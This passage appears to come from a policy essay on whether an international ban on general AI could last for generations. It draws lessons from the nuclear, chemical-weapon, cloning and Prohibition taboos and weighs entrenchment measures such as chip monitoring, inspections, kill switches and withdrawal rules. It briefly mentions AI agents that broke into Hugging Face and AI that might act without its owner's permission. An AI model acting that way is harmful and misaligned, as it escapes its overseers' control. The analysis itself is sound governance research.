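Young Americans seem to be the least comfortable with nuclear weapons, the opposite of what we would expect if taboos faded as memories did. Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) found that 48% of Americans aged 65 and over thought the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were justified, compared with 27% of those under 30. Among the under-30s, 44% thought the bombings were not justified. In the 2017 experiment, people over 60 were also more willing to bomb Iran.

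Approval of the 1945 bombings has also fallen over time, although polls make the decline look smoother than it was. Gallup found 85% approval in 1945 and between 53% and 59% from 1990 to 2005. Pew found 56% in 2015 and 35% in 2025, but the 2025 survey offered "not sure" as an answer, and a third of respondents chose it. Another 2015 poll, commissioned by Sagan, found that only 46% thought the bombing had been the right thing to do.

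El Baz and Kafura, in *Generational Attitudes in a New Nuclear Age*, suggest one reason for the age gap. Fewer than one in five adults in the two youngest generations think nuclear weapons have been very effective in preventing conflict, and both generations are less likely than their elders to think the weapons make the United States safer. Some of what looks like a stronger taboo may therefore be a lower opinion of the weapons' usefulness. That opinion would still help keep the peace, but it could change quickly if a war made the weapons look useful again.

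These surveys compare people of different ages at one time, so they can't show whether today's 25-year-olds will keep their views or become more like their grandparents as they get older. Polls on a superintelligence ban would have the same problem. To find out, pollsters would have to ask people born in the same years the same question for several decades.

Nuclear threats haven't obviously weakened the norm either. Smetana and Onderco surveyed Russians after the invasion of Ukraine, when Russian officials were hinting at nuclear war. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, public opinion on using nuclear weapons against NATO countries had stayed stable.

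### Chemical weapons after Syria

Governments have broken the taboo on chemical weapons many times. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, and Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* records some use in almost every decade since the First World War. Yet Richard Price, who wrote a history of the taboo, thinks it has grown stronger. In BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, he explains that people got used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas. The longer the weapons existed without being used, the more people believed that nobody should use them.

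On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area near Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the attack was strengthening the taboo against chemical weapons. Both sides in the civil war denied responsibility, which suggests that each thought it would lose support by admitting to the attack. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

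E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* lists reasons to doubt the taboo's strength. The United States, France and Britain discussed military strikes after the Ghouta attack but didn't carry them out, the Security Council couldn't agree on a process for assigning blame, and prosecutions looked unlikely. The Syrian government went on using chemical weapons. After a sarin attack in April 2017, the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase, and a year later it struck again with Britain and France. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

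Price was probably right that most governments still reject chemical weapons, because Syria's attacks didn't lead other armies to adopt them. But the taboo didn't protect the people of Ghouta. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* explains that a violation doesn't necessarily invalidate a norm, though growing numbers of violations erode it. A norm against building general AI could likewise survive failed attempts, but a single successful one might defeat its purpose.

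The two weapons taboos also prohibit different things. The nuclear taboo covers use but not possession, and nine states keep the weapons. A ban on general AI would have to prevent anyone from possessing it, since the system might act without its owner's permission. The chemical convention is closer to such a ban because it requires members to destroy their stocks. The United States finished destroying its declared stock in 2023, 26 years after it joined.

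### Cloned and edited babies

Biologists have kept to the prohibition on human cloning, though they largely know how to do it. In 1996, Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and many countries soon outlawed cloning people. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned human, even in the United States, which has no specific federal law against making one.

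The rule against editing an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants can inherit has already been broken once. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls born that autumn. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but fertility clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the girls to unknown risks for little benefit.

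More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day or so. He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. The court also convicted two colleagues and confirmed that a third edited child had been born. China later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos.

This looks like a taboo working after the fact. Scientists in other countries didn't rush to copy He Jiankui, and his own government punished him for an achievement it might have celebrated. But although the profession condemned him afterward, it had failed to stop him. Several American scientists had known something of his plans and didn't raise a public alarm, perhaps because they thought somebody else was responsible or that a private warning was enough.

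The norm is also under pressure again. By 2025, American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing, while three professional bodies were calling for a ten-year international moratorium. Some of the founders and investors would have been students when He Jiankui made his announcement. The start-ups present their work as preventing serious disease, an exception that is hard to refuse.

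### Two bans that ended

American alcohol prohibition began in January 1920 and ended in December 1933. It was based on a constitutional amendment that 46 of the 48 states ratified, and as late as 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who helped write it, thought repeal was nearly impossible. Economists estimate that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level at first, then recovered to 60 or 70%.

Prohibition was repealed because voters changed their minds, not because a new generation replaced them. Most voters in 1933 had been alive in 1920, and many had been adults. Before the ban, they saw the harm saloons did to families. Once it was in force, they saw gang murders and poisonous liquor, and after the Depression began, they also noticed the lost jobs and tax revenue. Many people had never stopped drinking and felt no shame about it, so the law never had much of a taboo behind it.

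The other case comes from Japan. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how Japanese smiths copied Portuguese firearms after 1543 and armies used them in enormous numbers. Japan then supposedly went back to the sword under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. Perrin offered this as proof that a society can abandon an advanced weapon, and people who favour restraint in other technologies have cited it ever since.

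Historians now reject much of the story. David Howell has shown that Tokugawa farmers owned many guns, which they used to protect crops from boar and deer. Officials registered and licensed these guns, and the regional lords kept gunners in their armies. Japanese gunmaking fell behind Europe's mainly because the country was at peace for more than two centuries, with no foreign war that required better weapons. When American warships arrived in 1853, the lords and the shogunate began buying modern arms.

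So the Japanese case is an example of gun control under a government with no serious rivals, and it is little evidence about taboos. It does suggest that a restriction can last for many generations if nobody needs the restricted thing very much, which stopped being true in Japan within a few years of the Americans' arrival.

### What the lasting taboos have in common

The prohibitions that lasted share four features, and a ban on general AI would have some of them only in part.

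| Prohibition | Harm people have seen | Everyday use | Lawful alternative | Profession that teaches the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using nuclear weapons | Two destroyed cities | None | Conventional weapons | Armed forces, in part |
| Chemical weapons | Gas casualties since 1915 | None as weapons | Conventional weapons | Armed forces and chemists |
| Cloning people and editing embryos | Failures in animals | None | Fertility treatment, embryo screening | Doctors and biologists |
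| Alcohol | Drunkenness, then crime under the ban | Very common | Few people wanted one | None |
| General AI | Attacks by less capable agents | None, but related tools are everywhere | Permitted tools | None yet |

Six or seven cases are too few to prove that these features cause a taboo to last, especially since people remember the taboos that succeeded. But the survey experiments directly support the third feature, because American respondents were much more willing to use a nuclear weapon when the conventional alternative was less effective. If that pattern applied to AI, a taboo would weaken whenever general AI seemed likely to do a lot that permitted tools couldn't.

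At first, people's habits would favour the ban, because nobody would have to give up a general AI they already relied on, whereas drinkers had to give up alcohol when Prohibition began in 1920. But people would use permitted AI tools all day, while revulsion at sarin stays intact because people have no daily contact with anything like it. Somebody who has worked happily with AI for thirty years may find it hard to feel revulsion at a slightly better version.

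Professional teaching is the feature that a ban could change most. Biology students learn early that cloning a person would end their careers, and the people who could help, such as embryologists and clinic directors, have learned the same. AI engineers have no licensing body, and the leading companies recruit them by promising that they will build what a ban would prohibit. But the profession isn't united behind building general AI, since Hinton and Bengio signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence. After twenty years of a ban, the profession's teachers might be people who had never worked on general AI and thought less of anyone who tried.

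He Jiankui's case suggests that such teaching would have to make engineers feel obliged to report a colleague's project and tell them where to report it. An embryo experiment gives many people a chance to object because it requires patients and a clinic, but a small AI project might involve only its own staff.

### A harm that nobody has seen

A successful ban would keep people from ever seeing the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. The taboo on human cloning is the nearest thing to a precedent, since it formed before anyone had cloned a person. But people had evidence of the dangers from animals. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and many later clones died young or had serious defects. People also had objections that didn't depend on predictions, such as that cloning would mean manufacturing a child. The case for banning general AI relies much more on a prediction, and each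 decade without a catastrophe would give people a reason to think the prediction was wrong.

Descriptions of a disaster can partly substitute for living through it. The War Prevention Initiative, summarising research on the nuclear taboo, reports that substantial numbers of Americans, and sometimes a majority, seem willing to launch a nuclear attack when they lack vivid information about the consequences. Vivid, specific accounts lower that support. For decades the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave such accounts in person, and Inkstick's *Amid Eroding Taboo, the Fight Against Nuclear Weapons Continues* describes how few survivors are left. Films, photographs and recorded testimony remain. Supporters of an AI ban would have only fiction and forecasts to illustrate the main danger, both of which a sceptic can dismiss.

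Real incidents would be more persuasive. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 gave legislators an example to cite, but they killed nobody. As a warning, the incident resembles an accident at a research reactor more than Hiroshima. It could support a taboo if schools and journalists kept describing it as a near miss. It could also look quaint by 2060, when people might assume that engineers had fixed the problem long ago.

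The cases of Syria and He Jiankui suggest that an incident strengthens a norm most when people recognise it as a violation and someone is punished for it. As of July 2026, there was no ban to violate. If inspectors caught a secret project early in a ban's life and rival governments joined in punishing it, that might strengthen the taboo more than any accident would. A government that concealed the discovery to avoid a diplomatic quarrel would lose that opportunity.

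### When the newcomers become the majority

Suppose a country has equal numbers of people at every age from 18 to 80. After a ban has lasted 31 years, half of the adults will have been children or unborn when it began, and after 62 years, all of them will have been.

Suppose also that 70% of the original adults support the ban and keep supporting it, but only 40% of the newcomers do. Overall support would fall below half after about 41 years. If 60% of the newcomers supported it, overall support would never fall below 60%, even after everyone who remembered the ban's beginning had died. Legislators tend to be older than voters, so the change would reach them later. For the first 42 years of the ban, any 60-year-old member of parliament would have been an adult when it began.

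The figures for support are invented, and the figure for newcomers matters most. The weapons taboos give some reason for optimism about it. Young Americans did not live through the war that the atomic bombs ended, so they may find it easier to judge the bombings by the deaths they caused. In Price's account of chemical weapons, people also become more opposed over the decades. Both cases would fit a ban that becomes less likely to fail as it ages.

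People raised without general AI would have no jobs or companies that depended on it, and they might regard it as their parents regard human cloning, as something that decent scientists don't do. But they would also have grown up without the fear that produced the ban, so they might be more tempted than their parents were by the promise of a cure that permitted tools couldn't provide.

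## Proposals to protect a ban against erosion

Supporters who can't count on every later generation to want the ban could try to make it hard to repeal, leave or break, an aim known as entrenchment. Nobody has tried such measures on general AI, so the evidence comes from draft texts, engineering studies and the record of similar measures in other fields.

### Keeping the breakout time long

The Iran nuclear deal, which the United States later left, was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. A proposal posted online before the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026 applies the same idea to AI. Governments would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one, and would set the limits to keep that time to at least two to three years. The proposer thinks governments need about a year to react. The rest is a margin for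 error, since experts might estimate three years when the real figure is one.

Developers now use AI models to help build the next ones, so the last fifth of the progress toward dangerous AI should take less time than the fifth before it. Someone who violated the ban by starting from a model that is harmless in itself could therefore have very little work left to do.

Governments could lengthen the breakout time by restricting either models or chips. In the proposer's rough example, allowing GPT-6 under a given cap on chips might be about as safe as allowing only a weaker model under a cap twice as high. If somebody leaked a method that made training much more efficient, the authority in charge would withdraw the best permitted model or lower the cap.

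This would hurt people who use today's best models. The proposer thinks AI that can do AI research on its own is only one or two years away at the present pace, so a target of two to three years would require undoing some progress. It would mean destroying at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's most capable models. But a model is a file, so no inspector could be certain that a company had deleted every copy. Governments also couldn't recall models that anyone can already download, which were six to eight months behind the leading ones.

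The rule could also erode because it relies on estimates. Inspectors can count chips, but they can only guess at a breakout time. Officials who wanted a looser ban could assume that a violator would make more mistakes. They could then loosen the ban and keep the official figure at 30 months while the true one fell.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets people keep existing models and chips, and focuses on new ones. It would forbid research into more efficient AI chips, partly because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. Its council could also cap yearly chip production, allowing enough to replace old chips plus "modest expansion for approved applications". If that expansion were 5% a year, the world's stock of AI chips would double in about 14 years and grow more than elevenfold in 50.

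Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and closing the factories, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They weren't convinced this was worth losing useful permitted AI, because they expect inspectors to be able to track the chips.

How much that matters depends on what a violator could do with a few hidden chips. Carlsmith calculates that if methods kept improving at the usual rate, a violator with 1% of a leader's computing power could match that leader's paused models in about four and a half years. The AI Futures Project expects a country hiding 1.5% of its chips to need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The two estimates concern different goals, and Carlsmith expects a pause to slow research, which would lengthen the first. But neither suggests that a ban could last fifty years unless governments also restrict research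 on methods.

### Tamper-proof records inside the chips

Inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than they can tell what its chips are doing. Article VII of the draft would let them use cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work. They could also require slow connections between chips to hinder training, which needs chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

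A more ambitious idea is to build inspection into the hardware. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports for the British research agency ARIA, describes a second processor that would sit beside each AI chip in a sealed enclosure. It would produce evidence of what the chip had done and could make it follow agreed rules in future. If anybody tampered with the enclosure, the chip would disable itself.

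Rival governments would have to trust the same device. Cryptographers have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards, so China would have reason to doubt an American design. The two sides could design the device together and make each other justify every choice. Or each could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock itself whenever the two processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the extra cost from about 5% to 10%, though these figures are only illustrative.

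They would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a factory slipped 1,000 tampered devices into its output, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. The chance would be over 99% with 5,000 tampered devices and about 1% with ten. Sampling would therefore work well against a government that needed thousands of chips to train a forbidden model, but it would do little to stop someone copying a powerful model out of a guarded data centre, which might take only one compromised device.

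The system could also fail without tampering if someone made chips that lacked the device or stockpiled old ones. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unmonitored computing power would remain available, but think the system could still govern the most powerful models. That is reasonable while powerful models need thousands of chips, but as methods improved, governments would have to keep renegotiating which chips the rules cover.

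Such devices don't yet exist in a form that would stop a determined government. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing them would take two to five years, with inspectors working on site until then. If the devices worked, they would ease rivals' fear of spying and might lower the cost of monitoring, which largely determined whether the agreement survived in Gan's model.

### Inspections, sanctions and force

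Under Article X of the draft, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule on paper. If one member demands an inspection, it goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Yet no member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared the quarrel that would follow or being inspected in return. After going unused for so long, the right may be hard to use. The draft leaves the two main powers to rely mostly on their own intelligence services, and would give both everything the inspectors learned.

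If one member suspected another of a violation, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or make the violator give up chips. Here too, the United States or China could protect itself with a veto.

Article XII avoids the veto by letting any member act alone if it has credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. The member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, if there was time. It could then sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to announce what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it couldn't use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression.

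Scher and colleagues cite the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. In both cases, strong states attacked a much weaker one that had no nuclear weapons. A Chinese strike on an American data centre, or the reverse, could start a nuclear war, whatever the two countries had promised. The threat of attack is therefore least believable against the two countries best able to build general AI.

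It would probably also weaken as the first incidents faded from memory and presidents became less willing to risk a war. A more aggressive government could instead use weak evidence of forbidden AI as a pretext for a war it already wanted.

One way to make the threat more believable is to make an attack less destructive. Carlsmith suggests that governments could build approved data centres where rivals could attack them if the agreement broke down. A strike on an isolated data centre in a desert would kill fewer people than one in a suburb, so a government might be more willing to order it, and the country attacked might be less likely to escalate.

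The draft doesn't require remote sites, because many data centres are already near cities and its drafters think most could be shut down without much harm to neighbours. Exposed data centres would also be tempting targets for terrorists and for governments with other grievances. Their owners could later add air defences or move important work elsewhere. Carlsmith similarly considers a peace based on mutual sabotage dangerously unstable, because it lasts only while neither side can defend itself.

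### Rewards for staying

Governments could also give each other a reason to stay in the agreement. Under the draft, only members could own large numbers of AI chips or the factories that make them, and only under supervision. A member could buy chips easily but would need the council's consensus to buy equipment for making them. The rule for equipment is stricter because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, whereas a country that joined, built a complete supply chain and then left could keep making chips indefinitely.

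Under Plan A, as Scott Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would move nearly all AI chips to licensed data centres and let each other's auditors inspect them. The two countries would raise the limit on AI ability together. Other countries would get data centres on their own soil, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it produced.

Sharing could create a rivalry of its own. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, America's would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years. China might find that as threatening as a secret AI project. Plan A would therefore confine the fastest growth to special zones that all the parties monitor.

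A ban on general AI, like Plan S, would leave less wealth to share, though permitted tools might still produce enough to matter. But a share of that wealth would keep a country in the ban only as long as leaving meant losing it. China is already developing its own chip industry, and if it could supply all its own chips, it would have little to fear from being cut off.

### What a state gives up when it leaves

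Article XV of the draft gives the agreement unlimited duration. A member could still withdraw under the usual "supreme interests" clause, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or destroy them. If it tried to build superintelligence after withdrawing, it would still be open to attack under Article XII.

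These terms go further than those of past treaties, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They address the main weakness of an ordinary notice period: the departing state keeps everything it needs. But a government that believed its supreme interests were at risk would be unlikely to hand over its most valuable computers, and North Korea's one-day notice shows that formal withdrawal rules can matter very little.

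The drafters mention three measures that wouldn't depend on the leaver's cooperation, though they left all three out of the text:

- American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres, allowing either government to shut down the other's chips permanently.
- Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences.
- The members could put the most important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left.

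Each measure would make a breakout harder but a crisis more dangerous. During a confrontation over Taiwan, for example, either side could use the switches for reasons unrelated to AI, so both would have a motive to disable them secretly. With year-long licences, a departing state could go on computing for up to a year. Week-long licences would shorten that period, but a single diplomatic quarrel could then stop the permitted tools that hospitals had come to rely on.

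### Consent of the legislature and longer notice

A law could prevent a new president from leaving an AI treaty without the legislature's agreement. In December 2023, the US Congress forbade presidents to leave NATO without either the support of two thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. Lawyers disagree about whether the Constitution allows this, and a president ignored an earlier law that required 120 days' notice before leaving the Open Skies Treaty.

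Courts elsewhere have enforced such requirements. In 2017 a South African court ruled that the government couldn't leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government cancelled its notice. The same year, Britain's Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed an act of Parliament to start leaving the European Union, and Parliament passed one about seven weeks later. A consent rule can stop a government that lacks parliamentary support, but it only briefly delays one that has it. Lithuania's parliament voted unanimously to leave the landmine treaty, so almost no consent rule would have prevented the withdrawal.

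Even an imperfect rule could help. In the earlier example, each of two powers had a 9% chance of leaving at each of its 14 changes of government in a century, and a 0.2% chance each year of leaving for other reasons. The chance that both would stay over the century was about 5%. If legislatures blocked half of the exits that followed a change of government, that chance would rise to about 18%. The gain would be smaller in China, because the standing committee of its legislature, which already has the constitutional power to end treaties, doesn't oppose the party leadership.

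A five-year notice period for withdrawal would outlast an American presidential term. A president who gave notice on the first day in office would have to win re-election to complete the exit, and a successor could cancel it. But a country whose rival really was cheating would have to stay bound for years or break the treaty itself. An exception for proven violations would help, provided that someone other than the departing government judged the evidence.

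### Rules that nobody may amend

Some constitutions contain rules that no majority can change. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids amendments that would affect its principles of human dignity, democracy and federalism. Those principles have lasted for more than 75 years, but the rule has faced little pressure because the main parties have wanted to keep what it protects.

Portugal tried the same method on economic policy. After its revolution, the 1976 constitution protected collective ownership of the main means of production from amendment. By the 1980s most politicians wanted to privatise state companies. The list of protected principles could itself be amended, so in 1989 parliament changed it to allow privatisation.

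Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term and forbade amending that limit. But in 2015 the Supreme Court set the limit aside, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later.

A ban on general AI would resemble the Portuguese rule more than the German one, because it would restrict an economic activity that could become more attractive with time. An unamendable clause might still hold off a hostile majority for one or two elections. But it would also prevent corrections made in good faith, and Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions that are hard to amend tend not to last as long. A clause could avoid some of these problems by protecting only the prohibition and leaving definitions and limits to ordinary law, although officials could then make the ban ineffective by changing the definitions.

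### Keeping the limits up to date

The draft would give this job to a technical body under a director-general, who would serve for four years and could be reappointed once. In an emergency, the director-general could immediately change the training limits, the permitted number of unmonitored chips or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

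Scher and colleagues think requiring consensus would protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. No country could raise a limit alone, but any country could also block the others from lowering one. Because a fixed limit allows more capable AI as methods improve, a government that wanted a weaker ban could get one just by blocking reductions.

The opposite default would be safer. The limit could fall every year by as much as methods were expected to improve, unless the council agreed to hold it steady. A single veto would then keep the ban strict. But the limit might tighten too far if progress slowed, and one stubborn government could force businesses to give up harmless work.

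To learn how fast methods were improving, the technical body would test models that developers had trained within the limits. This would raise a problem that Carlsmith describes with approving new systems. An evaluator may need to see a developer's most valuable secrets, and no international body could convince the United States that none of its staff worked for China. Anything that leaked would help secret projects. Developers might therefore reveal as little as they could, and the body's knowledge of the field would slowly go out of date.

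### Witnesses and professional memory

The draft depends heavily on people who report violations. Article X would protect employees, contractors, officials and suppliers, along with their families. It would cancel any contract that forbade them to speak, provide anonymous channels and oblige members to offer asylum. Punishing a whistleblower would itself be a violation. The main nuclear treaty has no such protection, so an engineer who reported a secret weapons programme would have only whatever protection domestic law offered.

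The drafters considered paying whistleblowers but worried that governments would see this as paying their citizens to betray them. A government hiding a project might see offers of asylum the same way. Neither payment nor asylum would help if the engineers on a secret project no longer thought general AI was dangerous.

Professional training could keep that belief alive. Molecular biologists set a precedent in 1975 at Asilomar in California, where they agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments. Canadian engineers have a longer-lasting custom. Since 1925, new graduates have taken an oath and received a plain ring, worn on the working hand, as a reminder of their obligations. The custom shows that a profession can repeat a lesson for a century, though nobody has shown that the ring makes bridges safer. A similar oath for AI engineers could include a duty to report forbidden work.

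Article VIII of the draft would forbid members to support prohibited research by teaching it, and within two generations few people might know how the leading models were built. That would slow violators, but inspectors need the same knowledge to recognise a violation. In the 2000s, the American nuclear weapons programme spent years relearning how to make a material code-named Fogbank, because it had kept poor records and most of the experienced staff had left. A ban would need a small group of trusted experts to keep studying the forbidden methods, though they would also be the people best able to break it.

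### Commitments that AI would enforce

Human institutions drift partly because their members die, forget and change their minds. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that general AI could remove these causes. An institution could store a detailed statement of its goals digitally, keep many copies and correct errors by comparing them. AI systems designed to pursue those goals could then run the institution without ageing or losing interest. If nobody else was strong enough to overthrow it, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

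Using a general AI to enforce the ban could bring the yearly risk of failure close to zero. The AI would never tire of inspections or retire and take its knowledge with it, and no election would replace it. But the ban forbids anyone to build a general AI. The enforcer would also have to pursue its goals reliably, and the usual reason for a ban is that nobody knows how to make a general AI do that.

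Supporters could enforce the ban with the tools it still permits. A narrow program could check licences or watch power use for as long as somebody maintained it, but it couldn't detect a route to general AI that its designers had never imagined. Supporters could also exempt one general AI from the ban to enforce it, but whoever controlled that AI would have the power the ban was supposed to deny to everyone. If nobody controlled it, the catastrophe the ban was meant to prevent might already have begun.

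If a ban covered only superintelligence, human-level AI could enforce it. Plan A, which comes close to this, would give AI systems what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government once people are very sure the systems are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040. Elected or party leaders would still decide policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. It could also hold governments to their agreements.

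This kind of enforcement would become available under a conditional ban on general AI only when the ban was ready to be lifted, and using it under a permanent ban would violate the ban.

### Power and mistakes that last

Carlsmith supports serious efforts to restrain AI, but his most pressing worry about them is that they could concentrate power. He is less worried about this within a country, because a regulator can approve a technology without owning it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. There is no neutral regulator between countries. The body that decides who may go ahead could easily merge with the project that builds the AI, or one country could become strong enough to impose the rules on the others.

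Restrictions on research make this worse, because to be confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving AI methods, governments would need surveillance that, in Carlsmith's words, "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself". He thinks a regime based on computing power could hold for at least a few years, but that one meant to last for decades might fail because research is hard to police.

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse their plan, which includes tracking researchers and centralising computers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built superintelligence that obeyed its orders, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. The plan would limit the risk of abuse by sharing control among several countries, defining inspectors' powers narrowly and making their work transparent.

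The reply is convincing if the alternative to the agreement is an unregulated race, but it is a weaker defence of making the agreement permanent, because the danger of abuse grows the longer the powers exist. The draft also shares control less widely than the reply suggests. Amendments take effect once the council agrees, so two governments could rewrite the rules for all the other members, who could only make recommendations.

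Entrenchment would preserve mistakes too. In 1861 the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have stopped any later amendment from giving Congress power over slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and four years later the country abolished slavery by amendment. If a ban on general AI turned out to be a mistake, for example because the danger was much smaller than people had thought, the most entrenched version would keep blocking medical advances that could have saved lives.

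Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and adding sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. But a sunset clause on the whole ban would make it much more fragile. If the members had to renew the ban every ten years and each renewal had a 95% chance of success, the ban would have only a 63% chance of lasting a century, even if nothing else went wrong.

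Governments could instead apply the sunset clause only to the most intrusive powers. The prohibition and the limits on chips would continue by default. The authority to question researchers or search private computers would lapse every few years unless legislatures renewed it. This would make abuse easier to stop, and a lapse would leave most of the ban in force. But as general AI became cheaper to build, the ban would depend more and more on those powers, and a legislature that declined to renew them could end the ban without voting on it.
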